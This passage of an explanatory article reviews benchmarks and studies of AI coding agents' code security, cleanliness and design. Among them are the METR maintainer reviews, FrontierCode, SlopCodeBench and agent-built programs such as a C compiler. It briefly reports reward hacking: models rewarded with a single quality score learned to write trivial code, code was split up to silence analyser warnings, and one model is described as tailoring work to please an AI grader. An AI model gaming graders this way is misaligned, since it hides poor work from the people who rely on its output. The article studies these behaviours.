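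The agents did best on memory errors, such as writing past the end of a list, where 34.3% of attempts both worked and were secure. A careful programmer checks for these anyway. The agents did worst where security depended on a policy that the description left out, like the rule about sales assistants. Only one of 144 attempts succeeded when the danger was that a program might reveal data to the wrong person.

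GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 also often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. Remembering a project could help an agent pass on SWE-bench, but here it could make the agent fail, because the version it remembered predated the fix.

Wu and colleagues then added one sentence to every task, asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and the share of its programs that worked hardly changed. The researchers did not tell the agent what the danger was, so it must already have been able to avoid many of these flaws. Most of the code was still insecure, and the reminder did little to stop programs from revealing data.

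These results do not show that agents write less secure code than people. Every task is based on code that had a vulnerability, so the original versions would score zero. The researchers also preferred complicated cases when choosing tasks from public vulnerabilities. Some policies may have been impossible to infer, in which case an engineer with the same description would have failed too. A fair comparison would give these tasks to engineers who had never seen the projects.

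Results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Sonnet 5.5, the model in the five-session test, produced working and secure code far more often on a different set of tasks. The six models in the larger benchmark are also older than Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Why finding may run ahead of covering

Agents can find many bugs in programs written by other agents. *FM-Agent* (2026) describes a system that searched several large programs written by coding agents and found 522 new bugs, even though the developers had already used unit tests, integration tests and reviews by several agents.

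Agents do better at finding bugs than at covering them all, partly because of how results are counted. A bug hunt that finds 50 bugs looks successful even if it misses 500, because nobody knows the total. Agents score lower when they have to deal with particular flaws. *SecProbe* (2026) gave agents 353 tasks in which they had to identify and repair vulnerabilities, and no configuration tested fully succeeded in more than 30% of its runs. Scores for writing secure code in the first place are similar.

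Repeated attempts also help an agent more when it is looking for bugs than when it is writing code. If an agent has a 5% chance of finding a certain bug on each independent attempt, it has a 99% chance of finding it at least once in 90 attempts. This works because the agent can confirm what it finds. Once an input makes the program fail, the agent can run it again and show the result to a maintainer. An agent that forgets about dinars when it writes the export gets no such signal, because it also forgets about them when it writes the tests, so the tests pass.

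Existing programs also give testers more to check results against. In the study by Naziri and colleagues, 78% of the tests were based on a property stated in documentation, and 41% compared a result with one from another run or another program. A new export has no manual yet, and often no second version to compare it with.

Attention probably matters too, since the hunter is told to look for problems, while the agent writing a feature is told to make it work. The one-sentence reminder shows how much difference such instructions can make. Effort alone seems to matter less, since Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps of the six agents and had the best security score.

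If finding a missed condition is easier than covering every condition, a team can have a second agent search the first one's code for gaps before release. In the example with 40 conditions, suppose the second agent finds 90% of the gaps the first one left, and somebody fixes them correctly. The chance of handling each condition then rises from 98% to 99.8%, and the chance of handling all 40 from 45% to 92%.

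That calculation assumes the second agent has different blind spots from the first. Using a different model should help. In the 450-task benchmark, at least one of the six models wrote working and secure code for 198 tasks, compared with 113 for the best model alone. But all six failed on the other 252. A second agent also needs to know what the code should do. If nobody has written down that sales assistants may see only their own invoices, and the agent does not infer this from the on-screen list, it will mistake the leak for a correct export however many inputs it tests.

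## Clean code as maintainers judge it

Maintainers can reject a change because its code is not clean, even if it works and handles every edge case. "Clean" is vague, and it is easiest to define by what maintainers check before merging.

### What a reviewer looks for

A change that adds the spreadsheet export could fail review in at least six ways.

| What the reviewer checks | Example of a fault | What it may cost later |
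|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The file leaves out unpaid invoices | Customers work with wrong figures |
| Meaningful tests | The only test checks that a file appears | Somebody breaks the export and no test fails |
| Limited scope | The change also renames forty functions in the invoice list | The reviewer has to check all forty, and colleagues' unfinished work no longer fits |
| Reuse of existing parts | The code copies the rule about who may see what | The copy goes out of date and leaks invoices |
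| Project conventions | A function is called `getInvoices` where two hundred others begin with `load` | An engineer who searches for `load` misses it |
| Readability | One function of 300 lines has the name `process` | Everybody who changes the export needs longer to understand it |

How code behaves is a matter of correctness more than cleanliness, but maintainers judge both in the same review, and studies of mergeable code usually count both.

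Reviewers also object to things that do no harm, such as a blank line in an unusual place. One test is to ask what would go wrong if the maintainer merged the change anyway. If nobody can name a consequence, the objection is a matter of taste. Conventions are harder to classify. The project could just as well have chosen `get` instead of `load`, so the original choice was a matter of taste. But once two hundred functions follow the pattern, engineers rely on it when they search, and an exception slows them down.

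Standards that a program can check should be the easiest for agents to meet. Many projects have a command that reformats code in the house style, and an agent can run it as often as needed. A command that detects the same permission rule written in two different ways is much harder to write.

### Four maintainers and 296 changes

In March 2026, METR published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 code changes made by AI agents. Two of the maintainers worked on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The changes were for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to check whether the tests had rejected good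 work. This had happened for only one of the 27 issues involved.

The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally would, and did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. They either accepted each change or requested corrections, and gave the main reason. METR made things somewhat easier for the agents by deleting debugging files they had left behind and telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

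The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that their projects had really merged, and accepted only 68% of them. They would have sent back about a third of the changes that had already passed review once. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's attempts, for example, its adjusted score would be

0.34 / 0.68 = 0.50

so the model would do half as well as the merged human changes did. An attempt that failed the benchmark's tests counted as rejected.

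On average, the adjusted score was 24.2 percentage points below the test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests, while maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR summarizes the result by saying that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing changes.

The adjustment is imprecise because it relies on only 47 human changes, whose true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The model with a 34% acceptance rate would then have an adjusted score between 42% and 62%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Some reviewers may also have recognised the human changes, since their own projects had merged them years before. That would have raised the human rate and made the agents look worse by comparison.

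Taste also played a part in the maintainers' rejections of human changes. On average, they thought the human changes were about 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they put around 85% of them at least 80% of the way there. So they mostly agreed that the work was nearly ready and disagreed about the last details. Taste does not explain the agents' results, though. Even when METR counted an attempt as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way there, the models scored only about half as well as they did on the tests.

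Besides untidy code, maintainers rejected some changes that passed the tests because they didn't fix the reported problem, or fixed it but broke something else. The mix of reasons varied by model. Maintainers accepted not many more changes from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of the newer model's failures were only about quality, while the older model more often failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models of the time, although about as many of its changes passed the tests. A model's test score is therefore a poor guide to how tidy its code is.

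METR does not present the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, while the human authors could mostly revise their work after review. METR expects better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks that normally run on a proposed change. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the 24-point gap was measured on agents that companies have since replaced several times.

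It is also unclear whether the gap was growing. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant among models that led the field at release. On scikit-learn, the trend was toward a smaller gap.

In an earlier and much smaller study in August 2025, METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's own staff reviewed 15 of its changes and judged none ready to merge. The four that had passed the developers' tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had documentation problems. The reviewers guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing change, while the whole task took a maintainer about 1.3 hours.

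### Putting a maintainer's standards in writing

Hiring maintainers to read hundreds of changes for each new model is slow and expensive. For the FrontierCode benchmark, maintainers write down their standards once, and a program can then apply them to any number of attempts. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version, which Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, released in June with 150 tasks. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks for 36 projects that they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each. The requests are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro. The agent also gets the project's general guidelines on tests, formatting and style, and has to work out the rest from the repository, as a new human contributor would.

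Every task has a rubric of weighted criteria, some of which are blockers. A change that fails a blocker scores zero, whereas in ExpertCrowd-SWE failing one only caps the score. Blockers cover correct behaviour and sometimes speed or scope. The other criteria cover problems, such as poor readability, that would not usually stop a merge. A change that passes every blocker but misses other criteria worth 15% of the weight scores 85%.

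A model's score is therefore its pass rate (the share of attempts that clear every blocker) multiplied by the average score of those attempts. Since no attempt can score more than 100%, the pass rate is at least as high as the score. A model that scores 45% would clear every blocker in at least 45% of its attempts, and probably a few more.

FrontierCode checks the agent's own tests by running them on the old code, where they must fail, like the fail-to-pass tests in SWE-bench. This check is weaker for new features, because a test that calls a newly exported function and checks nothing will still fail on the old code, where the function doesn't exist.

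Scope criteria limit which files an agent may touch and how many lines it may change. A language model can also judge whether an edit stays within, say, a single function. Another language model adapts the maintainer's tests to the names the agent chose, so that the tests aren't too strict, a problem OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. For readability and design, a language model scores the change against the maintainer's written description of what it should look like.

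As in ExpertCrowd-SWE, each author also tested the grader on a cheat and on a valid alternative solution. They then wrote four more solutions of differing quality to see whether the rubric could tell them apart. Cognition says this work led to an error rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. The announcement is inconsistent about what the figure measures. One passage refers to wrong solutions that the grader accepts, while another also includes correct solutions that it rejects.

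### A warning that prints correctly

One FrontierCode task shows how a change can get everything right that a user would notice and still fail. The maintainer of jsonschema, a C++ project, asks the agent to write a single function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in the project. The function must add the prefix "warning:" and always send the message to standard error, the channel on which programs report problems.

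Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the new function, as in this shortened example:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n"
              << "Some references may stop working.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it, and wrote the rest to standard error (`std::cerr` in C++) directly:

```cpp
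LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Some references may stop working.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text, so no test of the program's output can distinguish them. But the second works only as long as `LOG_WARNING()` writes to standard error. If an engineer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to send warnings to a file, the first line of each long warning will go to the file and the other lines will still appear on the screen. Having one function for warnings is supposed to let engineers make that change in one place. This is the same fault as copying the permission rule into the export.

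So the objection is about more than taste, but whether it should block a merge is less clear. The request does not mention multi-line messages, and a reviewer could explain the problem in one comment, which the agent would probably act on within a minute. Under FrontierCode's rules, the slip scores zero, the same as a change that does not work at all. METR's maintainers often rejected changes that their own projects had merged, so another maintainer of jsonschema might well have accepted this one.

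### The falls from version 1.1 to 2.0

In June, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results, scoring 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition reported the last figure first, but the other two imply a score of about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks, assuming the model did best at the same reasoning setting on each set. An agent could already often meet a maintainer's written standards on the easier tasks.

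Version 1.1 of FrontierCode dealt with agents that looked up answers. Agents may use the internet in legitimate ways, but an attempt scores zero if it consults a source that contains the solution, according to *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page by the benchmark-tracking research group Epoch AI.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed on 27 October, with harder tasks from more projects. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines and 67% more files than those in version 1.1, and its tasks have 43% more blockers. The tasks include security fixes and speed improvements.

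Cognition also put more emphasis on what it calls thoroughness. A thoroughness criterion covers something the request leaves out but a careful engineer would infer from the request and the code. For example, if someone reports a bug in one part of the program, the agent should check whether a similar part has the same bug and fix both. If a customer of the invoice company complains that the spreadsheet shows the wrong month, fixing only the spreadsheet would satisfy the request but could leave the same mistake in the PDF invoices.

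CNCF's *Benchmarking AI agent retrieval strategies on Kubernetes bug fixes* (2026) provides evidence from outside Cognition that agents make this mistake. It reports on agents that repaired bugs in Kubernetes, a system for running software on many servers. Their most common failure was an incomplete fix. In another case, a function reported an error that one caller should have tolerated. The proper fix kept the error and changed that caller to tolerate it, but every agent suppressed the error inside the function. The program then behaved much the same, but any other code that needed the error would no longer receive it.

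The scores fell very unevenly between the two versions. Each figure is for the model's best reasoning setting.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
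| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

On version 1.1, fewer than 11 points separated the best of these models from the worst. On version 2.0 the distance is almost 28.

Scores were bound to fall somewhat, because an attempt now has more ways to score zero. For a rough estimate, suppose a model's score *s* is its chance of clearing all the blockers, each blocker is independent of the others, and the new ones are as hard as the old. With 43% more blockers, the score would become *s* to the power 1.43. This gives 42% for Opus 5.5, which actually scored 45.5%, and 31% for Kimi K3, which scored only 17.7%. The extra blockers could therefore explain the best model's whole fall, but the weaker models lost much more than the number of blockers can explain.

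Cognition's emphasis on unstated requirements is one possible reason. A weaker model may follow instructions almost as well as a strong one but be much worse at noticing what they leave out. The changes are also larger in version 2.0, and weaker models may struggle with them. Cognition altered everything at once, so the scores cannot separate the two explanations.

The ranking of the top models deserves little weight. Epoch AI notes that FrontierCode 1.1 ran models in different programs, such as Claude Code, Codex and Devin, and this could account for a few points. The October figures are also no longer the newest. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, OpenAI had released its GPT-6.2 models by late November and included FrontierCode 2.0 among the benchmarks in its launch material.

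### Would an ordinary engineer pass?

Cognition has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a coding agent, and it benefits from showing that every model still often fails at problems it is working on. This is no reason to dismiss the results, but outsiders can do little to check them. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models cannot learn them, which also prevents outsiders from auditing them as OpenAI audited the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI lists scores for FrontierCode, but it copies them from Cognition's own leaderboard.

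A language model also grades some of the criteria, and its grades can be wrong or skewed by work tailored to the grader. The blogger thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will like and poor at working out what the user wanted, though this is one person's impression. Unreliable grading matters less for blockers on behaviour, because most of them rely on running the code. It matters more for readability, which only the grader assesses.

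Neither version has a human score, which is the larger problem for a comparison with people. Cognition's researchers solved some of the June tasks themselves to make sure the instructions were clear, but Lu and colleagues do not report how those solutions scored, so 45.5% could be far below a good engineer's score or slightly above it.

People might do worse than expected. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, up from 60% in version 1.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers often found edge cases that the human contributors had missed. In one task, an agent helping with the checking found a security hole in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

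A reference solution that differs from the merged change does not prove that the merged change would fail. The task authors may only have tidied it or cut it down to fit the request. But some merged changes surely would fail, including the one with the security hole if a blocker covers it. A maintainer who spends 40 hours on a task, with colleagues and AI tools looking for gaps, will set a stricter standard than the same maintainer reviewing twenty pull requests in a morning. FrontierCode measures agents against that stricter standard, which is sensible, but many working engineers would not meet it at the first attempt either.

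Cognition could measure how human engineers score with fairly little effort by running the merged human changes through its own rubrics, wherever its request matches the original closely enough. METR did the equivalent with its reviewers, who accepted only 68% of the human changes. This comparison would still favour the humans, because most of their changes had already gone through a round of comments. A better test would give engineers unfamiliar with the project the same short request and a single attempt.

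### Techniques for getting cleaner code

Since tests alone don't produce clean code, researchers have tried many ways to make models write it. Some ask for it in the prompt. Others have the model criticise and revise its own work, or add a second agent to review it. A common method uses a static analyser, a program that scans code for suspicious patterns without running it, and feeds its warnings back to the model until few remain.

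Kadam reviewed 628 studies of such techniques, up to October 2026, and then retested a selection under equal conditions. Only 70 of the 628 studies measured any quality other than the one the technique was meant to improve, so a technique that makes code more readable could make it less secure without anyone noticing. Where a technique did improve its target, correctness was unchanged, mixed or lower in about a quarter of the results, and nearly three in ten did not report it.

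Many techniques also call the model several times but are tested against a baseline that calls it once. Kadam therefore compared them with "best-of-*n*", which sends the model the same request *n* times, with no special instructions, and keeps the attempt that ranks best, partly by the analyser's count of problems. When each method had the same number of calls (four, eight or sixteen), best-of-*n* matched or beat quality prompts, planning, self-revision and a reviewing agent in at least 13 of 16 comparisons, on measures that the ranking did not use. Much of the techniques' apparent benefit came from having more attempts. With a single call, instructions to write high-quality code increased the number of problems that the analyser found.

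The feedback loop with the analyser beat best-of-*n*, but only by the analyser's own count. A language model judge rated the resulting code lower, whichever model had written it. For example, an analyser may flag any function of more than fifty lines, and a model can remove the warning by splitting a clear function into five pieces that make sense only together. Kadam's review found the same problem in training, where some models rewarded with a single automatic quality score learned to write trivial code.

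Kadam also tested 66 prominent techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. Of these, 51 improved the quality they aimed at compared with a single attempt. Only one beat best-of-*n* by more than the margin of error, and 22 were worse. Even if none of the 66 had a real advantage over best-of-*n*, one or two would still have come out ahead by luck.

The study has limits of its own. Kadam worked alone and used language models to help sort the literature, though he checked each of their decisions. Most of the measurements come from analysers and AI judges, which may miss effects of the techniques that a maintainer would value. Much of the comparison concerns short programs, which offer little chance to reuse an existing function or follow a project's conventions.

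The choice of model seems to matter more than the technique. Kadam found that, across thirteen current models, the more capable ones also wrote more maintainable and more secure code, but not faster code.

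## Design that survives later changes

A maintainer reviewing a change can only guess how it will affect later changes. For most lines of code, a bad guess does little harm because somebody can rewrite them in an hour. Strategic design means the choices that are hard to reverse, and the harm from a bad choice appears months or years after the code first works.

The spreadsheet export involves at least four design decisions. The engineer decides how to divide the code into modules. If she keeps spreadsheet details out of the code that selects invoices, a later PDF export can use that code as well. She picks a data format, and once a few hundred accountants have built templates around her columns, she can't reorder them without breaking the templates. She may rely on somebody else's library to write the file, and will need a replacement if its author stops fixing security holes. She also decides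 what not to build. A customer who wants one spreadsheet does not need a tool for designing custom reports, and the company would have to maintain that tool for as long as anybody used it.

### When a slower start pays off

Suppose design A takes two days to build and two days for each later change, while design B takes five days to build but only one day for each later change.

| Later changes | Total days with A | Total days with B |
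|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 22 | 15 |

With *n* later changes, A takes 2 + 2*n* days and B takes 5 + *n*, so they take the same time at three changes. A benchmark that stops after one change favors A.

The engineer does not know *n* in advance. If no changes and four changes are equally likely, A takes six days on average and B takes seven. A is then the better choice, although B would take less time if the four changes came. To choose well, she has to predict which parts of the program will change, which requires knowledge of the business as well as the code. The difference grows if the changes under A interfere with each other. If each one takes 10% longer than the one before, A takes about 34 days in total with ten changes.

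Most benchmarks can't reward B, because they grade one change to a repository that people designed. Two parts of Scale Labs' SWE Atlas come closer to testing design, one on refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and one on answering questions about a codebase. In both, though, the agent starts from a structure that somebody else chose.

### Agents that extend their own code

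*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can build on their own decisions. It has 36 problems of three to eight steps each, with 196 steps in total. At each step, the agent gets a new specification and has to extend its existing program without seeing the tests. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the structure.

In one problem, the agent writes a tool for searching source code, at first only in Python files. The second step adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters assumptions about Python through its first version has to rewrite much of it in the second step and again in the fifth.

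The researchers measured the code's quality in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, such as building a list item by item where a single filter would do. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and goes up by one with each "if" or loop. Each function then has a mass:

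mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of total mass in functions whose complexity is above 10. For example, a program might have one function of 100 lines with complexity 20, and five functions of 16 lines each with complexity 4. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 16 each, so erosion is 200/280, or about 0.71. Splitting the large function into five pieces of complexity 5 would reduce erosion to zero, whether or not the pieces made sense separately.

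None of the 15 models in the paper solved a whole problem. Erosion rose between the first and last steps in 77% of runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one run, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight steps. By the end, seven options each had their own nearly identical pair of branches, and the model had never moved the shared logic into a helper function.

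Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard included results for newer models by late November 2026. The strict score in the table is the share of steps where the program passed every test, including those from earlier steps. The core score counts only the tests for behaviour stated or shown in the current specification.

| Model and reasoning effort | Strict | Core | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per step |
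|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, high | 8.2% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 | $2.17 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
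| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |

GPT-5.5 fully passed 29 of the 196 steps and GPT-6 Astra passed 32, very little progress for a period when scores on other coding benchmarks rose quickly. Astra and Opus 5.5 both wrote less eroded code with extra reasoning, but Opus passed slightly fewer steps with it than without it, and cost four times as much.

Design explains only part of the low strict scores. If the agent misses one edge case in the first step and never fixes it, every later step fails too. When the tests from earlier steps are excluded, Astra's score at its highest effort roughly doubles to 31.6%. Many of the remaining failures may also be missed edge cases, since the agents do much better on behaviour that the specification spells out.

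### Is human code any tidier?

Orlanski and colleagues took the same measurements on 473 Python projects, from hobby programs to major frameworks. The human projects averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents. Popularity made little difference, as projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars had an erosion of 0.33. People's code also gets worse over time, but less often than the agents' code, with erosion rising in 53% of the human projects.

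The verbosity comparison somewhat favours people, because the researchers based their patterns of wasteful code partly on what they had seen agents write, and these patterns may miss people's bad habits. Astra's verbosity of 0.16 is now below the human average, but the leaderboard is hard to interpret because it also lists 83% of Astra's lines as matching a wasteful pattern. By the stated definition, verbosity should include all of those lines.

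Comparing how fast the code gets worse is harder still. Agents' erosion rose about five times as much per step as the typical human project's, but human engineers weren't given the same 36 problems, and the steps differ. An agent's step always adds a substantial feature, whereas the human figures come from up to 30 randomly chosen commits (recorded changes) per project, and the work between two of those could be one small fix or years of changes.

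The agents also worked under unusual conditions. *Reading the SlopCodeBench Paper* (arefiva, 2026) points out that they lost all memory of their reasoning between steps, and that the prompt gave almost no guidance on how to write the code. The memory loss seems a reasonable handicap, because an engineer who inherits a program often has only the code to work from. The lack of guidance matters more, because when Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 which kinds of clutter to avoid, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average. Yet the code usually still got worse from step to step, and only GPT-5.4's improved.

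Models do not all make the same mistakes, so one instruction may not suit them all. Orlanski compared Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.3 Codex when both were new, and found that Opus copied and pasted too much while Codex added too many layers of abstraction. In the export, Opus might write the permission rule three times, and Codex might build a general system for permission rules even though the company has only one.

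### Probes for particular design mistakes

*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 21 small C++ projects, or probes, to test whether an agent puts new code in the right place, which an erosion score can't show. Each probe comes with a change request and targets one of nine dimensions of maintainability. The agent has to pass both ordinary tests and a structural check for signs of a particular shortcut. The table gives the share of attempts that passed both, across 23 configurations of models with and without agent tools.

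| What a good change does | Attempts passed |
|---|---|
| Keeps a small change in one place | 48% |
| Reuses code the project already has | 32% |
| Keeps separate responsibilities apart | 15% |
| Adds new behaviour without special cases | 41% |
| Keeps interfaces narrow and their implementations interchangeable | 26% |
| Avoids needless dependencies between modules | 4% |
| Leaves the code easy to test | 45% |
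| Makes clear which part owns changing data | 59% |
| Keeps effects such as logging out of the core logic | 48% |

Each dimension has only two or three probes, so the percentages are rough. For example, the 59% for data ownership is the average of one probe that every configuration passed and another that only four passed.

In one probe, the agent has to repeatedly extend a function that adds two numbers so that it supports more number types. Seventeen of the 23 configurations wrote a separate copy of the function for each type. Their code passed all the tests but failed the structural check, because in C++ a single definition can cover all the types. The single definition is no harder to write, so it is better even if only one more change follows. Still, the copies are one line each, and some reviewers would not mind them.

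Another probe tests for a more serious mistake. The project already has code that checks whether a filter such as "priority 3" is valid, and the agent is asked to let users type filters on one line. It should convert the line into the form the existing code accepts and pass it on. Writing a second set of checks would be the same fault as copying the permission rule. None of the 23 configurations passed, which may mean the check is too narrow, since it partly relies on searching the code for particular function names. However, Zhu and colleagues tested their checks on good solutions, shortcuts and near misses before using them.

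On average, the configurations passed 36.2% of the probes, and the best passed 57.1%. Those figures understate what agents could do at the time, because even the ones with tools could only read files, not compile or run their code. Many attempts failed for ordinary reasons, including some that did not build. Of the 239 attempts that passed the ordinary tests, 64 (about 27%) failed the structural check because they took a shortcut that the tests could not detect, though Zhu and colleagues chose projects in which a shortcut was tempting.

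Agents passed 53.5% of probes with a single request and 20.6% of those with several successive requests. This fits the results from SlopCodeBench, although longer probes also give an agent more chances to fail. The newest models in the study were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which their developers have since replaced.

A related task, designing libraries for other agents to use, is still hard for more recent models. On LibraryDesignBench, which measures this skill, Snorkel AI lists Opus 5.5 first with 48.9%, followed by Fable 5.1 with 47.5%.

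### Rebuilding a whole program

These results seem to conflict with reports of agents building very large programs by themselves. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, has agents rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing their source code. The best-known result is for gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, which at 40 hours a week makes the model 6 to 49 times as fast. The best rebuilds failed one of 2,001 tests, an edge case in a rarely used command.

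The agent works without human guidance, but it starts with a lot of information. Epoch AI describes the original program, its documentation and the example tests as together forming a precise specification. The agent can run the original with any input and see what it prints, so it can settle almost any question about the program's behaviour within seconds. It can also check its own code against the visible tests as often as needed. On average, 34% of the tests stay hidden, which stops an agent from simply storing the expected answers.

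Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 44%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have solved only about 30%. No model fully rebuilt any of the largest programs, though even failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. The original programs are public, so some of the success may come from memory. But memory probably isn't the main explanation, because agents rebuilt several programs they didn't seem to have memorised and failed to rebuild others they seemed to have memorised.

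*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an even larger build from early 2026. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler from scratch in Rust. After nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, the agents had produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor.

Here, too, most of the specification already existed. C has a published standard, and any large C program can serve as a test. Analytics Vidhya's *Claude Agents Just Built a Fully Functioning C Compiler* reports that the compiler passed many of GCC's "torture tests", edge cases meant to break C compilers.

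Carlini did not direct the agents while they worked, but sahilds1 (2026), in *Link*, notes that he first had to design and build the tests, the working environment and the system that gave the agents feedback. Another summary, *Building a C Compiler with a Team of Parallel Claudes*, says that this way of working succeeds only when the tests are nearly perfect. The headline of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) seems fair.

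### Why a copy is weak evidence of design

Both builds show some ability to design. The agents had to divide a large program into parts, and a very bad division would probably have stopped them long before they passed 2,000 tests or built Linux. Agents are therefore no longer limited to making small changes to other people's structures.

But people had already made most of the strategic choices, such as which 40 commands biologists would need in gotree, what to call them, which file formats to read and which requests to turn down. The agent copied the results of those decisions, and a test would fail if it got any of them wrong. Similarly, if the invoice company asked for an exact copy of a competitor's export, the agent would reproduce the columns that accountants liked without having to know why they liked them.

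A copy also has a fixed target, so *n* is zero for the two designs above, and an agent loses nothing by choosing A. MirrorCode compares only the output of the finished program, and nobody has to extend it afterwards. The compiler provides a little discouraging evidence about upkeep because, according to sahilds1, Carlini wasn't able to fix some of its limitations. Bad structure could explain that, but the problems may also have been too hard for Opus 4.6 whatever the structure.

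Epoch AI could learn more by extending the test. After an agent has rebuilt one version of gotree, it could add the features of each later version in turn to its own code. If each addition took longer than the last, while additions to the original program did not, the structure of the agent's code would be the likely cause.

Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) is a small test that compares agents with senior engineers on a redesign. It uses Proof, a collaborative document editor that kept crashing after its launch and that more patches would not have fixed. Agents start from the same frozen code the engineers had and rewrite the live collaboration system. The engineers' rewrites scored 89 and 96. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 91, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63 and Opus 4.7 scored 33.5.

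Fable 5's result suggests that an agent can redesign part of a real program about as well as a good engineer, at least when people have already worked out what is wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 62.5 when it followed a plan by Opus 4.7, almost twice Opus 4.7's own score, perhaps because Opus 4.7 planned better than it built. The benchmark covers only one system and two human rewrites, so one lucky or unlucky attempt could change the ranking. A high score doesn't measure how well the new system will handle future requests.

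### Does structure matter if agents do the maintaining?

Some people reply that this concern is out of date. Engineers value clean structure because they read slowly and forget things, whereas an agent can read a whole module in seconds. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, simonw describes a team that already develops software without looking at the code. The team tests its programs against detailed copies of the outside services they use, which would once have been too expensive to build. If no person ever reads the invoice company's code, the unhelpful function name `process` hardly matters.

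The reply works better for names and layout than for structure. If the permission rule exists in three places, an agent that changes only two of them causes the same leak as an engineer who does. Agents search more patiently than people, but they still have to realise there is a third copy.

There is surprisingly little evidence on whether bad structure slows agents down. In SlopCodeBench, the average cost of a step more than doubled from the start of a problem to the end, even though agents rewrote a much smaller share of the code in the later steps. Poor structure may have made changes harder, but the programs also grew, and a larger program takes more reading even if it is tidy.

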